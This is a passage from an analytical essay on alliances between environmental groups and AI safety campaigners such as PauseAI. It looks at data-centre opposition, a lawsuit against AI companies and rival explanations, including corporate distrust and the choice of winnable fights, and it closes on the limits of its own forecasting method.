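A shared wish for a halt did not by itself produce joint action. No environmental group joined the November lawsuit against five AI companies, but three of the four plaintiffs had already signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. In London, PauseAI's main partner had a co-founder from Extinction Rebellion. These cases support Van Dyke and Amos's emphasis on existing ties, as does a finding they cite from the Wisconsin network, whose members began taking positions on issues they had previously left alone. Food & Water Watch may have changed in the same way after Senator Sanders supported its moratorium.

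Ties between groups did not guarantee cooperation either. Former Public Citizen staff founded Food & Water Watch in 2005, but it does not appear in either the lawsuit or the declaration. California's rules on who may sue could explain its absence from the lawsuit, but not from the declaration.

Limited resources restrict what the AI safety side can offer. When da Rui and Fournes appealed for funds in 2026, one commenter, who understood that PauseAI had money only until October, asked what would happen to its local groups after that. Regular meetings with larger organisations take staff time, which such a group can hardly spare. Larger AI safety funders could pay for a coalition, but the Ogoni problem might then arise, with local groups changing their demands to suit a donor from the technology industry.

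The predicted strains have so far appeared mostly in published criticism. Masley has criticised environmental groups' claims about water, and AlgorithmWatch has criticised Open Philanthropy's funding, but neither was criticising a partner. The alliances have yet to face the harder test of a government offer that satisfies only one side.

### Could something else explain these events?

Some of this might have happened whatever environmental groups had done in the past. Public alarm about AI rose in the autumn of 2026, and organisations with very different histories responded. Fight for the Future and Food & Water Watch both moved closer to the AI safety position that September. The alarm can't explain the data-centre campaign, which was already national in December 2025. It probably explains much of the timing of what followed, since the English Greens brought their plan forward because of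 the warnings, but it doesn't explain why some groups moved and others didn't.

Left-wing hostility to large technology firms is another possible explanation. Teirstein and Yoder cite a survey in which only 7 per cent of voters trusted technology chief executives to make decisions that affect their lives. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch told them that nobody can name the head of Exxon Mobil, but that technology executives are "real, actual villains to a lot of people". This hostility explains why unions and professors endorsed the data-centre bill, but it explains ordinary opponents less well. According to Gallup, 63 per cent of Republicans oppose an AI data centre in their area, against 75 per cent of Democrats. In another survey, 53 per cent of conservative Republicans opposed one, against 44 per cent of moderate Republicans.

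This explanation is hard to separate from the history, because distrust of corporations is part of the history. One test is how environmentalists treat AI that no large company owns. Someone guided by precaution would worry about a powerful public system nearly as much as a private one, while someone who mainly opposes big firms would prefer the public one. The English Greens want public money for AI, and some German Greens want a European rival to the American companies. Corporate distrust has been the stronger motive for these parties, which is bad news for AI safety advocates who hope shared precaution will hold an alliance together.

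Campaigners may also choose fights they can win. A planning board can refuse a data centre next month, whereas a treaty might take a decade. Beauchamp says the data-centre campaign feels like the early days of the fight against fracking, which extracts gas by forcing water into rock at high pressure. New York banned fracking in 2014 after people from both parties objected, and Beauchamp expected other states to follow. Instead, fossil fuel lobbyists and Republican officials presented the opposition as a green plot against working people, and only five states have a ban today.

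The search for winnable fights explains the focus on buildings at least as well as any theory of risk. It does not explain why Food & Water Watch also called for a ban on superintelligence, which Congress was unlikely to pass soon. But asking people to email Congress takes little effort, so it is weaker evidence of conviction than a long campaign would be.

### How much weight the scores can bear

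Four technologies are a small sample, and the cases are not independent, because campaigners carried arguments and contacts from each dispute to the next. The ETC Group fought GM crops, nanotechnology and geoengineering in turn, and Friends of the Earth opposed all four technologies at one time or another. The sample also leaves out technologies that environmentalists accepted or ignored, such as mobile phones, which produced no large Green campaign. A forecaster who counted such cases would have been less sure that environmental groups would oppose AI.

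Hindsight is a bigger problem. Anyone making these forecasts in late 2026 already knows about the data-centre ballots, and could easily pick out the parts of the history that lead to them. Bodega Bay looks like a precedent now, but in 2022 a forecaster could just as reasonably have started from *Clicking Clean* and predicted that Greenpeace would grade AI companies on their electricity. The failed forecast about company warnings is some reassurance, since someone choosing only successes would have left it out.

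The organisations have changed as well. Food & Water Watch did not exist during the first campaigns against nuclear power or GM crops, and Extinction Rebellion dates from 2018. Many of the 800 groups opposing data centres formed in the last few years, each over a single site, and their members may not know about Wyhl or Asilomar. The staff and supporters of older organisations may have different fears from their predecessors, as the younger Finnish Greens did when they dropped their party's opposition to nuclear power.
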